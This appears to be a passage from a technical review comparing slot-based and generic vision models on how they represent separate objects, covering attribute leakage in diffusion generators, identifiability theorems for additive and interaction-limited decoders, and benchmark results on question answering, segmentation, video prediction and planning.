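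Bradley trained generators on CLEVR images with one to three objects and gave them the objects' locations. A generator that received the locations as a grid could draw up to seven objects, and its estimates depended mainly on nearby information. A generator that received them as a list could draw only three, and its estimates also depended on distant pixels and locations. A version of the second generator that could use only nearby information could draw nine. This shows that restricting a generator to nearby information helps it draw more objects. It doesn't show that the original network had an unused representation of each object, because the restriction changed the architecture.

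In SDXL, a large text-to-image generator, Bradley found that the estimates depended mostly on nearby pixels rather than distant ones, but they also depended on many parts of the prompt. Bradley found more evidence of independence in the network's internal features than in its pixels.

### Attributes that leak between objects

Large generators sometimes give an attribute to the wrong object. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, note that text-to-image models score above 80% on prompts about one object but often below 50% on prompts about several. To find out how much the training data contributes to these failures, they trained small diffusion models from scratch on rendered scenes.

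One set of scenes showed a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 possible pairs. The researchers left some pairs out of training. The training scenes might include red spheres and blue cubes, but never both together. Performance on the missing pairs fell as more were left out, although a model that drew the two objects separately should handle them easily. Combinations of colour and number were harder, and combinations of colour and position were hardest.

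*The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) attributes leakage to attention, which mixes information across the image without confining it to individual objects. *DreamRenderer* (2025) limits this mixing in the generator FLUX. In selected layers, the patches of each object can attend only to one another and to the words that describe the object. The other layers have looser limits so that the objects still form a coherent picture.

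*DifFRACT* (2026) traced a possible colour leak between objects to features in a diffusion generator. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", features for red contributed slightly to the blue of the cup, with an influence 10 to 100 times smaller than that of the main features for blue. Amplifying the red features turned the cup red for three of five random starting points. For the other two, these features were absent from the traced connections, and amplifying them coloured the background instead. The experiment covers only one prompt, but it shows that the generator can use the same colour information for either object.

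Some leakage could already occur in the text encoder. *Follow the Flow* (2025) looked for words whose representations had picked up information from other items in a prompt. Excluding words that belong together, such as "old" and "man", it found unintended leakage in only 6.5% of cases. This figure is approximate because a language model decided which words belonged together.

Leakage within the image network seems to begin early. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) measured how well a diffusion model reconstructed photographs of two objects when the prompt described only one in detail. At high noise levels, which come early in generation, the error was larger on the other object. In one scene, the model applied a table's attribute to a clock, and the distortion disappeared when the prompt omitted the attribute. Stable Diffusion also settles the position of its main object in the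 early steps, so correcting it afterward might be too late.

### Information that does not reach the output

A generator can also contain information that has little effect on its pictures. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) found that some responses to visual illusions inside denoising networks weakened before the output or never reached it.

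*The Invisible Hand of Physics* makes a similar argument about video generators. It ran three generators backwards from existing videos to noise and trained linear probes on the activations along the way. Probes on one generator, WAN-1.3B, distinguished possible from impossible events with an average accuracy of 81% on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators receive as input performed at chance, so the generators must have made this information easier for the probes to read.

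The paper concludes that generators can represent physics correctly even when their own videos violate it. But the researchers tested the probes on videos they supplied, and a network might detect an impossible event in a finished video yet lack the information needed to avoid one in a video it is still generating.

The researchers tested whether the generators use the information by adding noise to one part of the network at a time during generation and measuring whether a probe's plausibility score for the video fell. Noise disrupts everything that part carries, including texture and motion, so a drop in plausibility would show that the part matters, but not that the generator uses the signal the probe found. Chen and colleagues' intervention is more specific because they adjust the activations towards a chosen position and check whether the object moves there.

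## When objects become separate parts of a representation without slots

In one image generator, features for an apple's red color could also turn a cup red. Separation, one of the three properties Greff and colleagues wanted in object representations, would prevent this by giving each object its own part of the code.

To state this precisely, let zₖ list the properties of object k in a scene. A code has separation if its numbers fall into blocks that each depend on one object:

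ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

Here ẑⱼ is block j of the code, and hₖ is an invertible function, so the block keeps all the information about its object. The properties of one object may still be mixed within its block. For example, a block for a ball at position (x, y) could store x + y and x − y, as long as it stores nothing about the other balls.

Probes don't test whether a representation keeps objects in separate parts. If a code mixes two objects by adding and subtracting their properties, a linear probe can undo the mixture and recover every property perfectly. The positions that probes found in single-vector representations could therefore come from codes that separate objects or from codes that mix them.

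### Codes that fit the data but mix the objects

Suppose an autoencoder learns from images of two balls that move only up and down, at heights a and b. The code (a, b) separates them. A second autoencoder could rotate this code by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b) / √2, v = (b − a) / √2

Its decoder rotates the code back, with a = (u − v) / √2 and b = (u + v) / √2, and then draws the same image as before. Both autoencoders reconstruct every image perfectly. But u and v each depend on both balls. For example, raising the first ball by one unit changes u by 0.71 and v by −0.71.

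The images alone do not determine which code is the right one, a problem called non-identifiability. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If the properties behind the images are statistically independent, there are infinitely many ways to transform the code so that every new number depends on every old one, while the distribution of codes, and so of images, stays the same. The theorem is about individual properties, but a transformation that mixes all the properties also mixes the objects.

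The theorem allows any decoder and assumes the learner has only images. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold when the properties are not independent. They also note that real images may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. Fitting the data therefore doesn't guarantee separation, but a particular model might still separate the properties because of its architecture, its training method or the kind of images it learns from.

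They also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders of six kinds, designed to give each property its own number. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the kind of model, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Most of the images showed a single object, so these results are more about separating colour from position than about separating objects.

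### Restricting how objects share pixels

One way to rule out the rotated code is to restrict the decoder. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann et al., 2023) assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object. The rotated code violates this assumption because the pixels of each ball depend on both u and v.

The rule alone would allow one block to hold two objects, so they also need a definition of a single object. They require that however an object's pixels are split into two groups, the groups share information. For example, the image of a ball might depend only on its horizontal and vertical position. Drawing either half of the ball takes both numbers, and drawing the whole ball takes the same two, so the halves share information. Two separate balls take two numbers each and four together, so they share nothing and count as two objects.

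If the true scenes satisfy both conditions, an autoencoder must give every object its own block when it reconstructs the scenes perfectly and its decoder lets only one block affect each pixel. The objects don't have to be statistically independent, so cups may appear mostly on tables. But the code must have exactly as many numbers as the scene has properties. The proof depends on this, because a block that encodes pixels from two objects then has too few numbers to describe them. Some of the information has to go into another block, so a pixel ends up depending on two blocks.

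Brady and colleagues turned the rule into a training penalty:

C = Σₙ Σⱼ﹤ₖ ‖∂xₙ/∂ẑⱼ‖ · ‖∂xₙ/∂ẑₖ‖

Each term multiplies the effects of two blocks on pixel n, so C is zero only if each pixel is affected by at most one block. They tested the theorem by training 180 small models on artificial vectors with two, three or five "objects". The models that achieved both low reconstruction error and a low penalty recovered the objects, as predicted. For images, the penalty took too much computation to use in training, so they measured it in existing models trained on rendered sprites, including Slot Attention. Models with lower values generally separated the objects better.

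Even these slot models did not separate objects completely. Each slot had 16 numbers, more than its object needed, and probes found information about other objects in it. The decoders presumably did not use this information. A slot model can therefore draw each object from a single slot even though that slot also changes when other objects change.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow objects to affect the same pixel as long as their contributions add up:

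x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

This rules out the rotated code only if the image depends on the properties in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If every pixel were a weighted sum of a and b, it would also be a weighted sum of u and v, and an additive decoder could use either code. But suppose one pixel has the value a². In the rotated code, this is (u² − 2uv + v²) / 2. An additive decoder can't produce the product uv, so it can't use that code.

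Lachapelle and colleagues trained autoencoders on small images of two balls. All the autoencoders had the same kind of encoder, and their codes had exactly as many numbers as the balls had coordinates. Some had an ordinary decoder, which makes them generic models, and others had an additive decoder. The table shows how well each ball's position matched one part of the code, on a scale where 100 is perfect, averaged over ten runs. The first two rows use a different measure from the last two.

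| Scenes | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Balls move vertically, unseen combinations of heights | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Balls move in both directions | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions related | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the images well, so the ordinary ones had the object information but mixed it together. On the first set of scenes, the 45-degree rotation would score about 70, close to the ordinary autoencoders' score. This is direct evidence that a generic autoencoder can fit simple scenes without separating the objects, even when its code has no spare capacity. A few poor random initializations account for most of the additive decoder's shortfall.

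The training images for the vertical scenes never showed both balls in the upper half. Unlike the ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could still draw both balls there, because it had learned to draw each one there separately.

Additive decoders can't represent one object hiding another. Suppose a pixel shows a red ball with brightness 0.8, and a blue ball with brightness 0.3 moves in front of it. The pixel should now have brightness 0.3. But the red ball hasn't moved, so its block still contributes 0.8, and adding the blue ball's 0.3 gives 1.1. Slot models avoid this by using masks, which let one slot reduce another's contribution to a pixel, so the theorem doesn't cover these models.

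Neither theorem covers interchangeable objects either, for the reason Mansouri and colleagues gave. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) still tested an additive decoder on them, using two balls that could be any colour between green and red. The code had to jump at some point as the balls changed. Such a jump can trap training in a poor solution, but training succeeded here.

### Interaction asymmetry

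Real objects cast shadows on one another and reflect one another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a weaker condition, that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. A car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half can't move without its back half.

They measure the complexity of an interaction using derivatives. Let xₙ be a pixel, and let p and q be properties of two different objects.

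- **Order 0.** No pixel depends on both objects: (∂xₙ/∂p) · (∂xₙ/∂q) = 0.
- **Order 1.** A pixel may depend on both, but one object can't change how the pixel responds to the other: ∂²xₙ/∂p∂q = 0.
- **Order 2.** One object may change how the pixel responds to the other, but every third derivative that involves both objects is zero.

The asymmetry holds at order n if different objects interact at order n or lower, and if the two parts of an object interact at a higher order however it is split. At order 0, this is equivalent to the two conditions in the 2023 theorem. At order 1, it covers the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues.

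A reflection shows the difference. Suppose a shiny cube reflects a cylinder, and a pixel on the cube has the value

x = b + s · c

where b is the cube's own brightness, s its shininess and c the brightness of the cylinder. The pixel depends on both objects, which violates order 0. If every cube is equally shiny, s is a constant and the two contributions simply add, so order 1 holds. If shininess varies, ∂²x/∂s∂c = 1, which violates order 1. All third derivatives are zero, so order 2 holds.

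Brady and colleagues prove, for interactions of order 0, 1 and 2, that an autoencoder separates the objects if it reconstructs the scenes perfectly and its decoder limits interactions between blocks to the same order as those between objects in the scenes. The proof also needs some technical conditions, such as that the training scenes form a connected set. The main idea is that if the code split an object across two blocks, the decoder would have to reproduce the complex interaction between the object's parts as an interaction between blocks, which the limit prevents.

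The theorem still covers real scenes only approximately. It requires any joint effect of two objects on a pixel to be a polynomial of low degree in their properties. When one object slides in front of another, the pixel switches from one colour to the other over a very short distance, which no polynomial of degree two can describe. A reflection that moves across the cube as the cylinder moves causes the same problem.

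### A transformer with two penalties

Brady and colleagues then built a model that follows the theory loosely so that it can be trained on images. Its encoder, a small convolutional network followed by a transformer, turns the scene into a set of vectors, which serve as the blocks. The decoder, also a transformer, gives each block k an attention weight Aₙₖ when drawing pixel n. The weights for each pixel add up to one.

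The training loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The capacity penalty is the usual one for variational autoencoders, which limits the information in the code. The attention penalty is

Σₙ Σⱼ﹤ₖ Aₙⱼ · Aₙₖ

The substitute for the penalty C is zero when each pixel attends to only one block. A pixel that divides its attention equally between two blocks adds 0.25. Using this substitute adds little computation because the network already computes the attention weights.

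The researchers trained every model from scratch on rendered scenes. The Sprites images showed two to four flat shapes on a black background, and the models trained on them had five blocks of 32 numbers each. The CLEVR images showed two to six solids with shadows and reflections, and the models trained on those had seven blocks of 64 numbers each.

Each decoder has two scores. The grouping score is the adjusted Rand index between the true objects and the groups formed by assigning each pixel to the block with the largest effect on it. The concentration score is the share of the total effect on a pixel that comes from that block, averaged over pixels. The table gives means over three runs, in percent. Slot Attention usually uses a broadcast decoder.

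| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites, grouping | Sprites, concentration | CLEVR, grouping | CLEVR, concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, broadcast | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, transformer | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, transformer | Attention | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
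| Transformer, transformer | Capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, transformer | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

With both penalties, the transformer did better than the slot models on Sprites and did nearly as well at grouping on CLEVR. The broadcast decoder had higher concentration on CLEVR but, unlike the transformer, failed to draw the reflections. A perfect concentration score would be wrong for these scenes, since some pixels depend on two objects.

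The capacity penalty alone brought all four scores within four points of the full model, while the attention penalty alone made both CLEVR scores worse, and grouping varied widely between runs. This is unexpected because the attention penalty is the one that limits interactions between blocks. Brady and colleagues found that training with the capacity penalty also reduced the attention penalty, even when the loss didn't include it, possibly because storing one object in two blocks wastes capacity.

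Both scores show which block the decoder uses to draw which object, but not whether a block stays the same when another object changes, which separation requires. These two properties are equivalent only if the encoder and decoder are exact inverses, and the 2023 experiments showed that slots can contain information that the decoder ignores. The researchers tried the earlier measure, which examines the blocks themselves, but it gave inconsistent results on CLEVR. The capacity penalty should remove much of the information that the decoder ignores, though the published scores don't test whether it does.

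### How generic is this model?

The model's code is a small set of vectors, slightly more than the number of objects in a scene. The same weights process every vector, so all objects get the same format. When the decoder draws a pixel, the vectors compete for a fixed amount of attention, much as slots compete for image features in Slot Attention. The model has no Slot Attention, and its decoder doesn't draw each vector separately, but "slot model with a weaker architecture" still describes it better than "generic model".

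This may explain why the transformer scored 80.5% and 92.7% on grouping without any penalties. In the original Slot Attention experiments, an ordinary network that produced separate vectors without competition scored only about 60 on similar scenes. The studies scored grouping differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transformer's attention already favours whole objects.

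For CLEVR, the autoencoders of Dittadi and colleagues used a single vector exactly as long as the transformer's seven blocks combined. Both kinds of model used a capacity penalty, so they differ mainly in the division into blocks and the transformers that process those blocks. Training the transformer with the same penalties on an undivided vector would show how much the division matters, but nobody has done this.

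*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also does without Slot Attention and starts with a code already divided into parts. Its training loss rewards codes whose parts can be recombined to generate images. The model consistently put each object into one part, while the methods it was compared with often split objects. Its object outlines on CLEVR were less accurate, probably because each part also stored the plain background, which the loss doesn't penalise.

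### Penalties and architecture

A strong enough penalty can impose the same restriction on a decoder as an architecture can. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a decoder is additive if and only if all its second derivatives across blocks are zero. A designer can therefore build the decoder as a sum of separate networks, or use an ordinary decoder and penalise those derivatives.

A decoder built as a sum and a decoder trained with a penalty on interaction behave differently when the restriction doesn't fit the scene. The sum can never draw one object hiding another. The penalty still allows interaction that improves the reconstruction enough, which is probably why the transformer could draw reflections. The amount of interaction that remains therefore depends partly on the scenes in the data.

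However, a penalty applies only to the scenes in the training data, while an additive decoder is additive for every possible code, including combinations of objects it has never seen. A model with a penalty may start to mix objects in such combinations. Brady and colleagues still chose penalties, partly because building the higher-order restrictions into the decoder made training difficult even on toy data.

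Both approaches require dividing the code into blocks in advance. A penalty on interactions between blocks can't be computed without specifying which numbers belong to which block. Treating every number as its own block would avoid this choice, but it would fail for objects, because a ball's horizontal and vertical position jointly determine which pixels it covers. Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the division from data.

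The attention penalty is therefore a milder way of imposing structure through the architecture, since it favours a structure that the designers chose with objects in mind. The capacity penalty had the larger effect, even though it treats every number in the code alike and contains nothing about blocks. This supports the idea that pressure to compress can favour whole objects, but so far the evidence comes only from models whose codes already had places to put them.

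### Encoders without a decoder

All these theorems restrict a decoder, but DINO and CLIP learn without one. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) asked whether an equivalent restriction could apply directly to an encoder. They studied familiar things in combinations that are missing from the training images, such as a penguin in a desert.

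An image has many thousands of pixel values, but real scenes vary in far fewer ways. Most small changes to the pixels produce an image that no scene could look like, and a correct encoder can respond to those changes in any way. At any single image, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder can provably be almost anything. The structure that separates objects appears only along the directions in which real images vary. For unseen combinations, those directions are unknown during training, so a penalty can't be based on them.

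The proof assumes that the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of properties in the scene. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, which allows up to 36 properties, for example six objects with six properties each.

Even with a good decoder, an encoder can fail on new combinations of objects. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved that an autoencoder can handle new combinations if its decoder has the right structure and its encoder stays consistent with the decoder. To make the encoder consistent, they used the decoder to generate images of new combinations and trained the encoder on them. According to *Interaction Asymmetry*, the method stopped working for images with more than two objects.

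The 2025 study used a similar replay method and also searched for the code whose decoded image best matches the input. On photorealistic rendered images, these methods improved performance on unseen combinations without additional data. Encoders trained from scratch without a decoder often failed and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. So if large vision transformers do separate objects, the amount and variety of their training images are a more likely cause than any simple restriction on the encoder.

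## How usable the object information is, compared with slot models

A network can learn to separate objects that are mixed together in a code, but it may have to be larger, see more images or train for longer to do so, which makes the code less explicit.

To measure explicitness, researchers train a second network, the downstream model, to do a task with the output of an unchanged vision model, much as they train a probe. Let A(R, s, n, c) be the accuracy that a downstream model of size s reaches with representation R, after training on n examples with an amount c of computation. Then R₁ is more explicit than R₂ at that budget if

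A(R₁, s, n, c) > A(R₂, s, n, c)

As with probes of different sizes, the result can change with the budget, and R₂ may catch up when the downstream model is larger.

### Question answering with 15 kinds of representation

Dittadi had suggested that question answering would be a fairer test of autoencoders than listing object attributes. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison using question answering in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, with 15 types of representation and 684 downstream models.

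A program generated 40 to 50 questions for most images in Multi-dSprites, CLEVR and CLEVRTex. One question might be how many small green objects have the same material as the purple cube, and another whether there are fewer spheres than large cylinders. A downstream transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers took the image representation and the question as input and predicted one of 20 to 24 possible answers.

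DINOv2, MAE and CLIP were trained on photographs and not trained further. Most of the slot models, and the variational autoencoder, were trained on the images used in the questions. One slot model, DINOSAURv2, applies Slot Attention to DINOv2's patch vectors and is trained to reconstruct those vectors instead of pixels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 15 layers, including results on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs.

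| Representation | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | Multi-dSprites | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 51.3 |
| MAE | 99.0 | 91.1 | 97.1 | 47.1 |
| CLIP | 96.5 | 75.1 | 94.1 | 47.3 |
| DINOSAURv2 (slots) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 51.1 |
| STEVE (slots) | 96.5 | 86.8 | 97.9 | 41.6 |
| Slot Attention | 92.5 | 55.3 | 95.4 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 54.5 | 51.9 | 76.8 | – |

With a large downstream model, the generic vision transformers did about as well as the best slot models, even on rendered scenes, which look unlike the photographs they were trained on. CLIP did worse on CLEVRTex, perhaps because the version tested was smaller and divided each image into only 49 patches, compared with 256 for DINOv2. The original Slot Attention did little better than the autoencoder on CLEVRTex, so slots help little when the model handles textured objects poorly.

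DINOv2 did worse than DINOSAURv2 on CLEVRTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA when the downstream model had two layers, but nearly caught up when it had five. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 contains the necessary information in a less explicit form. On VQA-v2, another set of questions about photographs, larger downstream models overfitted, so the researchers report only the two-layer results, which were 61.3% for DINOSAURv2 and 58.4% for DINOv2.

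CLEVR was an exception, apparently because DINOSAURv2's slots dropped much of the colour information. When asked for an object's colour, the downstream model was right 99.7% of the time with DINOv2 but only 63.0% with DINOSAURv2, which still reached 96.8% on shape. DINOv2 represents an image with about 262,000 numbers, while DINOSAURv2's seven slots have fewer than 1,800 in total. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues report that the results on CLEVR depended heavily on the training settings, so better settings might have preserved the colour information.

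### The autoencoder with a larger budget

The autoencoder did poorly with every standard downstream setup, so the researchers tried a much larger one on Multi-dSprites, with a 20-layer model trained on 320,000 images for 3 million steps. The autoencoder still scored lower than Slot Attention and DINOv2, whose downstream models had two layers and trained on 40,000 images for 600,000 steps.

More images would probably not have helped much. With a 15-layer downstream model, the autoencoder's accuracy rose from 68.0% with 40,000 images to 76.3% with 160,000, but only to 76.8% with 320,000.

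The length of the vector doesn't explain the gap either. The autoencoder's vector had 384 numbers on this dataset, as many as Slot Attention's six slots combined, and both models learned from the same images. However, the autoencoder's training determines which information the vector retains, so the autoencoder may have discarded details that the questions required.

### The same features with and without slots

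DINOv2 and STEVE differ in size, training images and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of slots. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for most of these differences by taking DINOv2 and SigLIP2 and comparing each model's patch vectors with slots built from those same vectors.

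They also made the questions harder by testing on new combinations of familiar properties. In their version of CLEVRTex, an object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which gives 192 kinds of object. They reserved 20% of these for testing. The easy training set used the other 80%, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%, or about 38 kinds. A downstream model might see leather teapots and large cones in training and then have to answer questions about a large leather cone.

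Each training set had 40,000 images, with three to six objects and about 42 questions per image. The study repeated the experiment with vehicles from Super-CLEVR and with scanned household objects in the style of MOVi-C. The downstream transformers had two layers ("small" in the table) or five ("large"). The table shows percent accuracy on unfamiliar objects in CLEVRTex for the easy (E), medium (M) and hard (H) training sets.

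| Representation | Vectors | Small, E | Small, M | Small, H | Large, E | Large, M | Large, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| Patches reduced by attention | 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Patches grouped by k-means | 7 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 46.9 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
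| Patches grouped by k-means | 128 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 80.6 | 66.0 | 54.1 |
| True object properties | – | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
| Question only | – | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

With the small downstream model, slots added 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points on the three levels (calculated before rounding). With the large one, the differences were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1. The patch vectors therefore contained most of the information that the slots contained, but the small model couldn't use it well.

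Slots helped most on CLEVRTex. On the other two datasets, they changed the small model's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points. With the large model, patches did slightly better on the easy and medium sets. Slots did better on the hard sets, but by at most 0.4 points, which another training run could easily reverse.

SigLIP2 gave similar results with the small downstream model, where slots scored 6.9 to 9.7 points higher than patches on CLEVRTex. But with the large downstream model, SigLIP2's patch vectors beat slots on all three levels of Super-CLEVR, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots match or beat patches when generalization is hard, but the result on the hard level of Super-CLEVR is an exception.

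### What the controls show

The "true object properties" row comes from an oracle, a downstream model that received a correct description of every object instead of an image representation. The large oracle was almost perfect on familiar objects, but after training on the hard set, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones was only 76.2%. Those errors therefore came from the downstream model, which had learned from too few combinations. So the low scores of DINOv2 and the slots on the hard set can't be due entirely to how they represent objects.

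On the medium set, the small model with DINOv2 patches closed about a third of the gap between the question-only model's score and the oracle's. With slots, it closed more than three fifths.

Having fewer vectors to process does not by itself explain why slots help. Kapl and colleagues added a layer that used attention to reduce the 256 patch vectors to seven, the same number as the slots, and trained it together with the downstream model. This lowered accuracy at every level. Expanding the slots to 256 vectors also made them less useful.

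The k-means method groups similar patch vectors and represents each group by its average. With seven vectors, it did far worse than slots, and it scored 32.6 points below the original patches with the large downstream model on the easy set. An average of similar patches may combine parts of several objects that look alike. With 128 vectors, k-means came much closer to the original patches but still did worse than slots at every level of CLEVRTex.

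These controls leave one difference between slots and patches. The slots were trained for 300,000 steps on the rendered images before any questions were introduced, while the patch vectors came from a network trained only on photographs. Some of the slots' advantage could therefore come from adapting to rendered scenes. Kapl and colleagues tried giving an ordinary attention layer the same preliminary training. It worked poorly, but they say it may have needed more tuning.

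Using only seven slots lowered the slot model's accuracy. With 11 slots and the large downstream model, accuracy rose to 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly above DINOv2 even on the easy set. A deeper downstream model brought no similar gain for DINOv2's patches. Their accuracy on the easy set was 83.8% with 15 layers, slightly lower than with five.

### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

Explicit information should help with familiar objects too, and the small downstream model did answer more questions about them correctly with slots than with patches. But with the large model, patches scored about three points higher than slots on familiar objects at every level.

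But the large model lost less accuracy on unfamiliar objects with slots than with patches. On the medium set, accuracy fell 23.1 points with patches (from 93.4% to 70.3%) and 16.6 points with slots (from 89.9% to 73.3%). The drops were more similar on the easy and hard sets. This suggests that slots can help a downstream model recombine properties, even when patches contain at least as much usable information about familiar objects.

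### Computation and number of images

In this study, a downstream model that reads 256 vectors needs about four times as much computation per step as one that reads seven. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots' best score, and with three times the computation it scored 3.5 points higher. On the hard version, it did not match the slots even with three times the computation. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slots, which matters less if many downstream models use the same slots.

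Slots also required fewer training images. On the easy version of MOVi-C, with training sets of 1,024 to 40,000 images, slots did better than patches at every size when the downstream model was small. When it was large, patches overtook slots only at 40,000 images. Neither representation helped much below about 8,000 images, where accuracy was close to that of the question-only model.

The variety of objects mattered more than the number of images. Nearly every model did at least as well with 16,384 images from the easy set as with all 40,000 from the medium set, which had half as many kinds of object.

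### Cutting objects out of the image

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers no longer need slots to get separate object representations, because a segmentation model can outline the objects and a generic model can then encode each one individually.

The evidence on outlines is strong. HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 images with labelled outlines but not on the MOVi-E dataset, scored 87.2 out of 100 for grouping pixels on MOVi-E. The best slot model in the comparison scored 71.1. The average overlap between each true object and the best-matching outline was 63.8% for HQES and 29.9% for the slot model.

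One test of whether separating objects is useful uses photographs and other images with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. The method, OCCAM, cuts out each object, places it on a grey background and enlarges it. CLIP then classifies one of the cutouts. The table shows accuracy in percent, measured on the worst-scoring group of images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

| Input to CLIP | Choice of cutout | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
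|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| Outlines from slots | Most certain | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
| Outlines from slots | True label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| Outlines from HQES | Most certain | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| Outlines from HQES | True label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

The highest scores, in the "true label" rows, depend on knowing the correct label, which a real system wouldn't. The method picks the cutout for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues present this as a way to separate the quality of the cutouts from the difficulty of choosing one. Without the label, they chose the cutout that a group of five CLIP models was most certain about. HQES still helped on three of the datasets, but on ImageNet-9 it did worse than using the whole image.

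The experiment also used CounterAnimals, a popular test that compares animals in usual and unusual surroundings. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with unusual surroundings. With HQES cutouts, chosen using the true label and placed on grey backgrounds, the gap was still 8.5 points, so background apparently explains only part of the difference.

This is a good argument against using slots just to find objects. It provides little evidence about whether generic models learn to represent objects, because labelled outlines already separate the objects and CLIP receives them one at a time. The tests also cover only the category of a single object. Enlarging each cutout removes the object's original size and position, which are needed to answer many of the questions in Kapl and colleagues' study. A system built on cutouts would have to supply those details separately.

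### Video prediction with separate objects

To predict video, a model has to capture how objects move and affect one another. *On the Benefits of Instance Decomposition in Video Prediction Models* (Suleyman, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) compares three versions of a transformer, trained from scratch on each of five datasets. One version encoded each frame as a whole. The other two used a segmentation model to divide the frame into objects, and only one of these let information pass between the object representations.

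The table shows LPIPS, an estimate of how different the predicted frames look from the real ones. Lower is better.

| Videos | Undivided | Divided, no exchange | Divided, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moving (filmed) | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.108 |
| Traffic (filmed) | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Two spheres (rendered) | 0.061 | 0.110 | 0.056 |
| Three spheres (rendered) | 0.068 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
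| Bottles and pots (rendered) | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.122 |

Dividing the scene helped most when several objects interacted, but only if the model could represent the interaction. When information could not pass between the objects' representations, the model predicted colliding spheres much worse than the undivided model did.

Suleyman and colleagues describe the models as similar in capacity. The total size of their frame codes did match, but the undivided model had 48 to 287 million parameters and the divided ones had 23 to 40 million. Extra parameters can help a model, but they can also make it overfit a small dataset. VideoGPT, another undivided model, had 67 million parameters and scored 0.153 on the bottles and pots, better than the study's own undivided model with 287 million. On the filmed people, VideoGPT scored 0.086, better than all three versions. The benefit of dividing the scene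 is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table, though it remains clear for the bottles and pots.

### Planning with patches, slots or a single vector

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared world models that plan with patches to ones that plan with slots in Push-T, the task with a dot and a T-shaped block. All the models started from the same DINOv2 features.

| World model | Input per frame | Success |
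|---|---|---|
| Patches | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.33% |
| Slots, same predictor | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.67% |
| Slots, predictor that fills in future vectors jointly | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.00% |
| Causal-JEPA | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.67% |

Simply replacing patches with slots made planning much worse. Causal-JEPA recovered most of the loss by hiding the recent history of some objects during training, so the predictor had to infer their movements from the other objects and the actions. It used about 1% as many input numbers as the patch model and planned more than eight times as fast, taking 673 seconds for 50 attempts instead of 5,763. In this task, slots greatly reduced computation but did not improve the results. A patch model with the newer predictor might have done better still, but the comparison did not include one.

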